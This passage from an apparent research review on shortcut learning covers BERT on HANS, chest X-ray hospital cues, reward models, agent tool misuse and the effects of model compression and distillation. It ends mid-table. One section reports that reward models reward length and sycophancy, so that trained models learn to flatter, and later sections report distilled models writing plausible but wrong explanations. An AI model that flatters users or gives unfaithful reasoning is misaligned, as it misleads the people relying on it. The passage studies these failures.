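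McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT's score rose to 100% on every part of HANS. Its MultiNLI score barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%, so a developer who looked only at MultiNLI would have had almost no reason to prefer the retrained model.

BERT could have achieved this by memorising the sentence patterns, so the researchers repeated the training with some patterns left out. BERT handled some of the missing patterns well. But when the researchers left out the passive sentences that entail their hypotheses and kept some that don't, BERT got all of the missing sentences wrong, probably because it had learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means no entailment. On another team's test of comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", the added examples raised accuracy on pairs that break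 the rule from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### An argument task that cue words could solve

In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a system reads a claim and a reason and chooses which of two statements connects them. In one example, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The right choice is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. People without training average about 80%. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) fine-tuned BERT on only 1,210 examples, and BERT's best run reached 77%.

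The word "not" was the strongest cue Niven and Kao found. In 64% of examples it appeared in just one of the two statements, and that statement was correct 61% of the time. Other common words, such as "is" and "do", were weaker cues. When they trained BERT on the two statements alone, without a claim or reason to connect, its best run still scored 71%.

They account for the remaining six points by adding the gain from restoring the reason (four points) to the gain from restoring the claim (two points). This sum is a rough guide at most, because it compares the best runs of separately trained models, and scores varied a lot between runs.

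A second experiment gives stronger evidence. In this task, negating the claim makes the wrong statement the right choice. Niven and Kao therefore added a second version of every test question, with the claim negated and the reason and both statements unchanged, so that the other statement was correct. A model that ignores the claim picks the same statement both times, so it gets exactly one of the two right. BERT averaged 50% on this balanced test, and its best run got 53%.

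Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. This fairly describes what fine-tuning on this dataset achieved, but it does not settle whether BERT could have learned the task from better data. There were very few original examples, and a model could do well on them by using the cues.

### Chest X-rays

The X-ray example that Geirhos and colleagues cite comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested it on new X-rays from both sources and from Indiana. In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2% of X-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% in the NIH data.

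They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to one without it. Random scoring gives 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.931 on the combined test set from NIH and Mount Sinai. Ranking those X-rays by hospital alone gives 0.861. Within a single hospital, where that information is useless, the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. In Indiana it was 0.815.

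Networks trained at only one of the two hospitals did no better in Indiana, with AUCs of 0.756 and 0.725, so there is no sign that pooling the data made the network worse at recognising pneumonia elsewhere. But pooling raised the score on the combined test far above the network's ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones within a single hospital.

To isolate the effect, Zech and colleagues selected five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had a 5% rate of pneumonia, and only the share of cases from each hospital differed between groups.

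| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal across the hospitals that supplied the training data, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. With the most unequal rates, predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76. The network's score on the test at the training hospitals rose to as much as 0.899, while its score in Indiana fell. The rise is better established than the fall because the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

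A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. The metal tokens that technicians place on patients helped, but the network could also identify the hospital from most individual regions of an image, so covering the tokens would not have removed the shortcut.

Datasets assembled early in the COVID-19 pandemic were worse still, because developers often took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design with 408 positive X-rays from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. Their networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their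 predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain, and simpler networks lost just as much.

DeGrave and colleagues then changed the suspected features directly. X-rays carry small markers that show which side of the body is which, and the style of the markers differed between the sources. When the researchers pasted in a marker more typical of the positive images, the networks' estimated odds that the patient had COVID-19 increased. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.

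DeGrave and colleagues also found that testing at a new hospital may not expose every shortcut. Some differences in how patients were positioned also appeared in the Spanish data, so a network could use them in both places and still appear to generalise. They concluded that real signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

More careful data collection can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later study, trained networks to detect specific shortcuts and found differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images of COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists. The same networks found no such differences in three collections curated by medical professionals, though those collections may contain other shortcuts. Collecting more images of the same kind is a less reliable remedy, according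 to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*.

### Newer data and newer language models

Language models now write some of the training data that people used to write. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes three inference datasets that language models wrote in place of crowd workers. Classifiers that saw only the hypothesis could still predict the labels well. Those trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on the human-written ones in SNLI, which suggests that sentences from different language models contain some of the same cues to the label.

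In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model still relied on the original cues, treating "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as signs of contradiction. The main model was trained with a correction that gives less weight to examples with strong cues. This correction was meant to change the reasons behind the model's answers, but removing it lowered accuracy on the standard SNLI test by only 0.20 percentage points.

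A more consequential case is the reward model, a language model that developers fine-tune to predict which of two responses people will prefer. They then use its scores to train other models. It gives each response a score r, and the usual training procedure assumes that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the scores matters, and any feature that usually distinguishes preferred responses can produce that difference. Suppose the reward model adds 0.01 to the score for every word, whatever the word is. A response that is 100 words longer than another then has an estimated 73% chance of being preferred. If people in the training data mostly chose longer responses, this rule fits the data fairly well even though it doesn't measure quality.

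In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) describe length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) as shortcuts of this kind. A model trained on the scores can learn to be long-winded or flattering. Their remedy includes a penalty that grows with the correlation between the score and each shortcut. In their experiments, the remedy made reward models more accurate on several sets of preferences that differed from the training data. But developers have to know which shortcuts to penalise and be able to measure them. Length is simple to measure, but sycophancy is much harder and may require another language model as a judge.

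### Agents that call the wrong tool

In these examples the shortcut affects the answer, but in a language model that uses tools it can affect an intermediate step and leave the answer correct. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which Python is useful. The reward depended only on the final answer.

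The researchers added a meaningless cue to every factual question, such as a label resembling a web index number. They then gave the model mathematics problems with and without the cue. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the label raised the rate of web searches from 0.9 to 40.1 per 100 problems. Accuracy hardly changed (83.0% with the label, 84.4% without), so a developer who checked only the answers would have missed the effect almost entirely.

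A second cue, an instruction to put the final answer between a pair of tags, lowered accuracy more. On GSM8K, the trained model scored 81.6% with the instruction and 93.4% without it. Before training, the instruction had made almost no difference.

Yang and colleagues used this instruction to test how reliable a cue has to be. They varied the share of training questions with the instruction that were paired with search, from 100% down to 50%. The last two columns show how many percentage points the cue raised the search rate on two sets of mathematics problems.

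| Cue questions that went with search | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The effect is strong at 80% and above and essentially absent at 70% and below, since even a model trained without any cue showed increases of 1.5 and 1.8 points. However, each row comes from a single training run with one cue, and the threshold probably doesn't carry over to other tasks. In the argument task, "not" pointed to the right statement in only 65% of the training examples it covered, and BERT still relied on it. One plausible reason is that a model can easily tell a mathematics problem from a factual question, so a weak cue adds little, whereas the intended feature in the argument task is very hard to learn.

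Cues that suggested programming, such as the header of a code notebook, had little effect on the mathematics problems. The model had made almost no progress on those problems during training, while its accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. Yang and colleagues infer that a cue becomes tied to a tool only once the model has learned to use the tool well. The meaning of the cue matters too, because programming cues attached to the factual questions increased searches by at most 3.5 points. These comparisons also rest on one run each, so the link with competence is only a reasonable hypothesis.

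To remove the shortcut, they changed the reward:

total reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary tool calls)

Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each call was necessary, which is a form of process supervision. With the new reward, the search rate on mathematics problems with a cue fell to 0.3% or less, and accuracy stayed roughly the same as in training without cues. The judge's task was easy here because a mathematics problem almost never needs a web search. Where the need for a tool is less clear, the judge's mistakes would become part of the reward.

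### Features that a model has but does not use

A model that follows a shortcut may still compute the intended feature but give it too little weight in the output. As in the two-feature example in the previous section, a neural network's last layer usually multiplies each feature computed by the earlier layers by a weight and adds up the results. Bad weights in this layer can therefore produce a wrong answer even if the earlier layers have computed every feature needed for the right one.

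In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson took image classifiers that relied on shortcuts such as the background of a photograph, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. The retrained classifiers matched or outperformed those trained with leading methods for preventing shortcuts. The last layer can only reweight features that the frozen layers compute, so those layers must already have been computing the intended feature before the retraining.

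In the two-feature example, training left a weight of a on the intended feature and 3a on the shortcut, so the shortcut had most of the influence. Suppose both weights are reset to zero and retrained, without changing the features, on data where the shortcut equals 3y in half of the examples and −3y in the other half. The two halves push the shortcut's weight in opposite directions by the same amount, so it stays at zero, and only the weight on the intended feature grows.

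McCoy and colleagues make a similar argument about BERT. An earlier study had found that BERT could match verbs to their subjects, which requires distinguishing a subject from an object. Yet the version fine-tuned on MultiNLI got every subject–object swap wrong. McCoy and colleagues think that fine-tuning is unlikely to have erased the ability, and that the training data never made clear that it mattered for inference. They did not check for the ability inside the fine-tuned model. Their successful repair doesn't prove that the ability survived either, because they retrained all of BERT's weights on 30,000 examples, which could have taught it something new.

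*Spurious Tool Use* provides behavioural evidence that the web-index label overrode the trained model's ability to recognise that GSM8K problems didn't need a search. Without the label, the model searched on fewer than 1 in 100 of these problems, so it had not lost that ability.

It is more accurate to say that such a model does not use the intended feature than that it does not know it. Someone relying on the answers gets the same wrong answer either way when the shortcut fails, but a developer may be able to repair the model by retraining its last layer on a small set of well-chosen examples. The developer then supplies what the original training left out, which is information about which feature counts. If the earlier layers never computed the intended feature, or discarded it, retraining the last layer cannot recover it.

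### Whether larger and better-trained models rely less on shortcuts

Pretraining on a large body of text seems to weaken some shortcuts. Of the four models that McCoy and colleagues tested, only BERT had this kind of pretraining, and it best resisted the broadest version of the word-overlap rule. When the hypothesis rearranged the premise's words but did not follow from the premise, BERT was right 16% of the time, still far below chance, compared with 1% to 2% for the other three. On sentences that joined two nouns with "and", BERT reached 39%, and the others 1% or less. BERT also differed from them in design, so pretraining may not explain all of the difference. On the version of the rule about unbroken runs of words, BERT scored 4%, slightly below the 6% of an older model that received each sentence's grammatical structure as input.

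A stronger model can also rely on subtler cues instead of an obvious one. Niven and Kao found that the word "not" appeared in a smaller share of the arguments that were easy for BERT than of those that were easy for two simpler models. BERT had learned when to rely on other words instead. The larger version of BERT also did better than the smaller one on the original test, with a best run of 77.0% compared with 68.5%. But the larger version averaged 50% on the balanced test, so its higher score on the original test did not show that it understood arguments better.

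## What shrinking a model keeps and loses

Developers often compress a fine-tuned model before they release it. Even if accuracy stays the same, compression can change how much the model relies on each feature.

### How the three methods work

Magnitude pruning, the simplest kind of pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. Developers often prune in stages during fine-tuning so that the remaining weights can adjust, and stop when they have removed a chosen share of the weights, called the sparsity. In the earlier two-feature example, the intended feature contributed a·y to the logit and the shortcut contributed 9a·y. Pruning the smaller weight removes the intended feature's contribution. The logit falls from 10a·y to 9a·y, so the model still gets every training example right. But if the shortcut is 0 in a new example, the original model has a logit of a·y and answers correctly, while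 the pruned model has a logit of 0, which favors neither answer.

Quantisation rounds the weights to a small set of values. With 4 bits per weight, a simple scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7 and one scale factor for each group of weights. If a group contains the weights 0.42, −0.13, 0.68 and −0.70, dividing the largest magnitude by 7 gives a scale of 0.1. The procedure then stores 4, −1, 7 and −7, and the model computes with 0.4, −0.1, 0.7 and −0.7. A weight of 0.04 in the same group would become zero, the same result as pruning it. More careful methods use sample text to reduce the damage from rounding. GPTQ, for example, compensates for rounding errors by adjusting the weights it has not yet rounded, so that each layer's output on the sample changes as little as possible.

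In distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities. These come from the logits z, one for each possible answer, through a formula with a temperature T:

p_T(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the teacher's logits for three classes are 8, 4 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%, which is almost the same as naming the first class. At T = 4 they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, so the student also learns that the teacher considers the second class more likely than the third. Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, gives the usual loss:

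α·T²·KL(teacher ‖ student) + (1 − α)·(−log p(y | x))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p·log(p/q), which is zero when the student's probabilities q equal the teacher's probabilities p. Both sets use temperature T, and the factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures. The second term is the ordinary loss on the correct label, and α sets the balance between the two. The student gets credit for matching the teacher's probabilities, whichever features it uses to do so. (Developers can also train a student on reasoning that the teacher writes out, the subject of the next section.)

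Abbasi's experiments show that a student can take very little from its teacher when a developer tunes distillation for accuracy. He trained networks to identify the web service behind an encrypted internet connection, and chose the distillation temperature (T) by macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight. T = 1 scored highest. To test whether students came to resemble their own teachers, he distilled the same small network from each of two teachers with nearly equal accuracy. At T = 1, neither student's scores were detectably closer to its own teacher's than those of a student trained without a teacher. At T = 4, both students' scores were slightly closer, by 0.007 and 0.026 in rank correlation, but the students' macro-F1 was about 0.016 lower than without distillation.

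### Equal accuracy with different answers

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. After compression it gets 6 of those 70 wrong and 6 of the other 30 right. It still scores 70%, but 12 answers have switched between right and wrong. The number could be as high as 60, if the compressed model got all 30 of the other questions right and only 40 of the original 70. In general,

change in accuracy = (wrong to right) − (right to wrong)

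flips = (wrong to right) + (right to wrong)

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues introduced this count of flips for compressed language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). They tested six ways of quantising the chat versions of Llama 2 and Yi on seven benchmarks. The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, where it scored 63.2% before compression.

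| Quantisation method | Change in accuracy (points) | Flips (% of questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | −0.55 | 3.32 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | −0.24 | 3.73 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | −0.76 | 4.05 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.45 | 4.26 |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −0.78 | 5.65 |

In the last row, about 3.2% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 2.4% from wrong to right. Smaller models usually had more flips, up to 13.6% on MMLU, and easier benchmarks had fewer.

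The gains nearly cancel the losses, even though any change to a right answer makes it wrong and only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer on a four-option question makes it right. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the margin, the difference in probability between the model's first and second choices. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the margin averaged 0.758 on questions it got right and 0.434 on questions it got wrong, so small disturbances changed wrong answers more easily. The 4-bit bitsandbytes version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. About half of the changed wrong answers became right, presumably because the right option had often been the model's close second choice.

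Flips therefore happen mostly where the model was already unsure. A little noise can reverse a near-tie even if the model uses the same features as before, so a flip doesn't show that its reasons have changed.

Some flips would also occur without compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites a study of two decision models that counts only the flips beyond those caused by changing the software engine, restarting it or grouping the questions differently. In the Llama 2 results, 8-bit GPTQ flipped only 0.26% of answers, which is a rough upper limit on the flips that would occur without compression. Such flips therefore probably explain little of the 5.65% in the last row.

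Dutta and colleagues also tested longer answers, using the mathematics problems in GSM8K. Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.5% both before and after 8-bit quantisation, yet 12.4% of its answers flipped. They report no method with very few flips on this benchmark, so it is harder to say how many of these flips were noise. A small change early in a long solution can also change the rest of it.

GPT-4 scored the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's open-ended conversations 7.43 out of 10 before 4-bit quantisation and 7.02 after. The 13-billion-parameter version's score rose from 6.52 to 6.81, a rise that Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in the judging.

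An example from Dutta and colleagues shows that the original model isn't always a good standard for reasoning. The models were asked what happens to the radius and period of a satellite's circular orbit if its speed decreases. The original model answered that both increase, which is right because slower circular orbits are wider. Both quantised versions answered that the radius shrinks. Dutta and colleagues also rate the original's explanation as correct, but in it the satellite's potential energy stays constant while its altitude rises, which is impossible. The original model seems to have given the right answer with faulty reasoning, and compression then made the answer wrong.

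A larger study, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026), compared 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies and recorded how often the most probable next token changed, rather than the whole answer. For a given model and body of text, this rate grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. A small disturbance of size ε shifts the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to ε, but raises the KL divergence only in proportion to ε². Cutting the KL divergence to a quarter should therefore roughly halve the number of changed tokens.

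The number of tokens that compression changes doesn't show how much harm those changes do. Almeida Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B with two methods that changed nearly the same share of tokens on GSM8K. Magnitude pruning lowered the model's accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8.

### Whether compression increases reliance on shortcuts

Researchers have to look at which examples a smaller model gets wrong to learn whether compression changes the reasons for its answers. Sara Hooker and colleagues did this for image networks in 2019. *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) summarises their finding that compressed networks do badly on a particular set of images, called compression-identified exemplars.

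Du and colleagues found a similar concentration of errors in language. They pruned BERT while fine-tuning it on MultiNLI, then tested it on Gururangan and colleagues' Easy and Hard sets. The Easy set contains questions that can be answered from the hypothesis alone, and the Hard set contains the rest. BERT was 16.1 percentage points less accurate on the Hard set than on the Easy set with 40% of its weights removed, and 22.7 points less accurate with 85% removed.

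They also used HANS, the test set on which the word-overlap rule is right exactly half the time. They compared pruned models, two distilled models (DistilBERT and MiniLM), and two undistilled models of the same size as the distilled ones.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, uncompressed | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| 28 of 144 attention heads removed (three versions) | 84.0–84.2% | 53.7–55.5% |
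| 40% of weights removed | 84.0% | 54.7% |
| 60% of weights removed | 83.4% | 52.8% |
| DistilBERT, distilled | 82.3% | 51.2% |
| MiniLM, distilled | 83.1% | 51.4% |
| First six layers of BERT, not distilled | 80.8% | 51.6% |
| Six-layer model pretrained from scratch, not distilled | 81.6% | 52.2% |

The models with fewer attention heads (units that combine information from different words) are the clearest case. Their accuracy on MultiNLI hardly changed, but they lost 4 to 6 points on HANS. The HANS averages alone don't distinguish a model that follows the word-overlap rule more strictly from one that has become worse at these sentences, since either change would bring accuracy closer to 50%. The widening gap between the Easy and Hard sets makes greater reliance on cues the more likely explanation.

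The table gives much weaker evidence against distillation. The two distilled models scored within about a point of the undistilled ones on HANS, so most of their loss seems to come from being smaller than BERT. Du and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the compression process plays a significant role. They measure the relative drop from ordinary to shortcut-breaking tests, with uncompressed BERT set to 1. Averaged over three tasks, the distilled models scored 1.16 on this measure, and the undistilled ones 1.16 and 1.13. These differences are too small to conclude much from. Also, DistilBERT and MiniLM learned from BERT before any of the models were trained on MultiNLI, so no teacher could have passed on a shortcut specific to that dataset.

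The size of the effect also depends on the task. In fact-checking, DistilBERT scored 1.7 points lower than BERT on ordinary questions, but 7.0 and 4.1 points lower on two test sets built with questions where a shortcut fails. In recognising paraphrases, it scored 1.0 point lower on ordinary questions and only 0.8 and 0.1 points lower on two such test sets.

Abbasi tested the effect of distillation more directly by planting a shortcut. He gave each of the 102 web services a code from 0 to 7 and added a code to every connection in the training data. The code was the service's own in a chosen share of the examples and random in the rest. Because 12 or 13 services share each code, the code narrows down the answer without determining it. After training, he measured how much macro-F1 dropped when the right codes were replaced with wrong ones, which shows how much a network relies on the code.

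| Share of training examples given the service's own code | Drop, teacher | Drop, student without distillation | Drop, distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| 90% | 0.103 | 0.185 | 0.196 |
| 100% | 0.800 | 0.945 | 0.870 |

At 50% and 90%, both students relied on the code almost twice as much as the teacher, which had about 22 times as many weights. How the students were trained made little difference. The distilled student lost slightly more at 90% and less at 100%. Before running the tests, Abbasi predicted that distillation would increase reliance at these two levels, but the distilled student lost 0.032 less on average. Three training runs at each level may have been too few to detect a small increase.

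Both studies suggest that small models rely more on shortcuts because they are small. A plausible reason is that networks tend to learn simple features, and one with few weights has less capacity for the complicated patterns that identify a service, so an easy cue has more influence on its answers. Abbasi's result may not hold for a large language model and its student, because it comes from one artificial cue and one kind of data, and his teachers were tiny compared with language models.

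Abbasi also distilled teachers that relied on the codes into students whose input didn't contain them, so the students couldn't use the shortcut. These students had the same macro-F1 as students of shortcut-free teachers but were slightly more overconfident. Their calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.0086 higher.

### Whether explanations survive compression

A quantised language model can still write explanations of its answers, but it learned to write them at full precision. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, tested six Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, at full precision and after 4-bit and 8-bit quantisation. The models either explained their answers in words or produced a counterfactual, a small edit to the question that should change the answer.

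The researchers used several tests to check whether the explanations were faithful. In one, they biased the examples in the prompt towards a particular answer and checked whether the explanation reflected the bias. Another, CC-SHAP, measures how closely each input part's contribution to the answer matches its contribution to the explanation, on a scale from −1 to 1. For counterfactuals, they had the model answer the edited question and checked whether its answer changed as intended.

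On average, quantisation caused only small declines, at most 4.4% in explanation quality on automatic measures and 3.9% in faithfulness. The faithfulness of counterfactuals fell by only 1.5%. Some quantised models did better than the originals, and no quantisation method best preserved accuracy, quality and faithfulness together.

One quantised copy accounts for much of the average decline on the bias test. On a set of inference questions, Qwen2.5-14B passed this test 90.0% of the time at full precision but only 41.8% after 4-bit GPTQ quantisation. Its pass rate fell by similar amounts on the two other datasets. The average decline over all models and datasets was 3.4 percentage points, or about 1.6 without this copy. Other 4-bit copies of the same model stayed close to the original, so the cause is probably specific to this copy and not to 4-bit precision in general. The other faithfulness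 measure, CC-SHAP, moved in the opposite direction for this copy, rising from 0.819 to 0.895 on the same inference questions.

Wang and colleagues also had 48 people rate explanations for coherence and trustworthiness. They generally preferred explanations from full-precision models, with differences of up to 8.5%. Language models acting as judges mostly agreed with each other but not with the human raters. Neither group could see how the models had reached their answers, so these ratings measure how convincing an explanation is, not whether it is faithful.

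Researchers can also explain an answer from outside the model, by estimating how much each input word contributed to it. LIME does this by removing words at random and observing how the model's output changes. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) applied LIME and a related method to five language models on eight datasets, while removing up to 16 of each model's attention layers, which pass information between tokens. It started with the layers that changed their input least on a small sample of text.

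They judged the explanations by two measures. Let m(x) be the model's confidence in its answer to input x, and let the top k% be the words that LIME ranks as most important.

comprehensiveness = average over k of [m(x) − m(x without the top k%)]

sufficiency = average over k of [m(x) − m(the top k% alone)]

The averages cover values of k from 10 to 50. Suppose a model is 90% confident in an answer. If removing the top words lowers its confidence to 30%, the difference is 0.6, so those words mattered a lot. If the model is still 80% confident when it sees only the top words, the difference is 0.1, so those words were nearly enough for the answer. A faithful explanation should therefore have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

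Removing up to eight layers usually lowered accuracy by less than 0.06, but the two measures often changed independently of accuracy. The most striking case is Llama-3 8B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 |
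| 8 | 0.823 | 0.336 | 0.116 |

Removing one layer made LIME's explanations much worse on both measures without affecting accuracy. Tropeano and colleagues note that a general loss of confidence can lower both scores, but it can't explain this result, because sufficiency rose. Removing three more layers then brought both scores most of the way back. The layer removed first was still missing, so the model can't have permanently lost something the explanations depended on. Both measures also depend on LIME as well as the model, so a low score may mean that LIME picked the wrong words.

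Other cases are less clear. On RTE, a set of inference questions, removing one layer from Llama-3 left accuracy almost unchanged (0.697 before, 0.700 after). Comprehensiveness got worse (0.141 to 0.078), but sufficiency improved (0.143 to 0.105). On the film-review dataset SST-2, Llama-2's accuracy stayed at 0.49 however many layers were removed, but the model had little accuracy to lose because 0.49 is no better than guessing between two answers.

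## Distilling reasoning into a smaller or faster model

A student trained on its teacher's output probabilities gets no account of how the teacher reached them. Developers can instead fine-tune the student on solutions that the teacher writes out, usually keeping only those with right answers. This method is called trace distillation. For a question x, a trace z and an answer y, the loss is

−log p(z | x) − log p(y | x, z)

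Minimizing the first term makes the teacher's trace more probable, and minimizing the second makes the answer more probable given the trace. If the trace has 300 tokens and the answer is one letter, 300 of the 301 target tokens are in the trace. The student can lower the first term by learning the facts behind the teacher's statements or just by learning how such statements are usually worded.

A second procedure makes a model faster by training it to answer without writing out its steps. Readers then have no reasoning to check. Trace distillation does give them written reasoning, but that reasoning can be wrong.

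### A medical model with better answers and worse explanations

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested trace distillation on MedQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions. The teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2 and the student was the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B. They tested the student on 1,273 new questions before and after distillation, sampling 64 responses per question and taking the most common answer as the model's final answer.

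They then split the trace of the first of the 64 responses into steps and had another language model, Kimi-K2.6, label each step as correct, wrong or uncertain. This judge was given the question, the answer key and one step at a time, so a persuasive overall argument could not affect its labels. Its instructions were to ignore tone and confidence and look only for factual errors.

| Measure | Before distillation | After distillation |
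|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one response | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy, vote of 64 responses | 74.7% | 84.4% |
| Calibration error | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| Steps judged wrong | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| Steps judged wrong, where both models answered correctly | 22.1% | 37.5% |

The error rates exclude steps the judge labelled uncertain, about 9% of the total. The teacher's traces had an error rate of 17.3%, so the student did not simply copy the teacher's mistakes. The last row covers the 784 questions that both versions of the student answered correctly in the response the judge examined. Keeping only responses with correct answers would therefore not remove the difference.

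The distilled model also wrote shorter traces. The judge's counts work out to about 5.6 correct and 2.4 wrong steps per trace before distillation, and 3.2 of each afterwards. The error rate rose more because correct steps disappeared than because wrong ones were added. Jiang and colleagues checked whether the lost steps were just headings and similar scaffolding, which are easy to get right, but the error rate still rose by 17.0 percentage points when they excluded these.

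Many of the wrong steps sounded plausible. They named the right kind of disease but overstated how strongly two conditions are linked, or ruled out an alternative for a false reason. The error rate rose most, from 31.1% to 61.8%, in steps that proposed or weighed possible diagnoses. But seeing the answer key may have led the judge to mark reasonable alternatives as wrong. When the judge didn't see the key, the rate for these steps rose only from 33.2% to 43.3%.

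### How well the audit holds up

Hiding the key had much less effect on the overall result. On 500 of the questions, the error rate still rose from 28.8% for the original model to 46.2% for the distilled one. Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the judge was reacting to style, since the original model tended to write numbered outlines and the distilled one wrote smoother prose. After Kimi-K2.6 rewrote each model's steps in the other's style, the error rates were 26.1% for the original model and 47.7% for the distilled one. A gap of more than 13 points also remained when they split both models' traces by sentence or into blocks of equal length.

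Using two other language models as judges gave results in the same direction, but this evidence is weaker. The measured error rate rose from 9.7% to 17.3% with GLM-4-32B and from 18.2% to 26.0% with Hunyuan-A13B, but these judges left more than half of the steps undecided. If every undecided step counts as correct, the gaps shrink to 1.6 and 0.25 points. With Kimi-K2.6 as the judge, the gap stays at about 18 points whether undecided steps count as correct or wrong.

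A clinical expert then labelled 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. Weighted to represent the full set of traces, these labels gave error rates of 27.4% for the original student model, 40.7% for the distilled one and 2.4% for the teacher. This supports the judge's ranking and shows a clear gap between the teacher and the student. But 150 steps across three sets of traces are too few to rule out that the 13-point gap between the original and distilled student is due to chance.

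### Where the extra right answers came from

For each question, Jiang and colleagues ranked the options by how often the original model had chosen them in its 64 responses. Distillation changed the vote from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. In 123 of the 159, the right option had been the original model's second most common choice. The vote changed to right on only 7 of the 48 questions for which the original model had never produced the right answer.

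Voting magnifies small changes of this kind. Suppose 32 responses give a wrong option, 28 give the right one and 4 give something else. If 5 responses switch from the wrong option to the right one, the right option wins 33 to 27, although its share of the responses rises by only 8 points. Across all questions, the average share of responses with the right answer rose from 71.4% to 76.2%, about half the rise in the vote's accuracy.

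The student therefore mostly learned to choose better among answers it was already giving, which helps explain how its answers could improve while its explanations got worse. Choosing one of four options may need only a slight preference, which general knowledge of the subject can supply. An explanation contains many claims about symptoms, mechanisms and alternatives, and the student needs a fact to support each one. Imitating the teacher's style makes the student more likely to make such claims whether or not it has the facts.

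### Where the effect was smaller or absent

Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with other student models on 500 MedQA questions. They also repeated it with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The accuracies in the table come from single responses.

| Student and test | Answer accuracy | Steps judged wrong |
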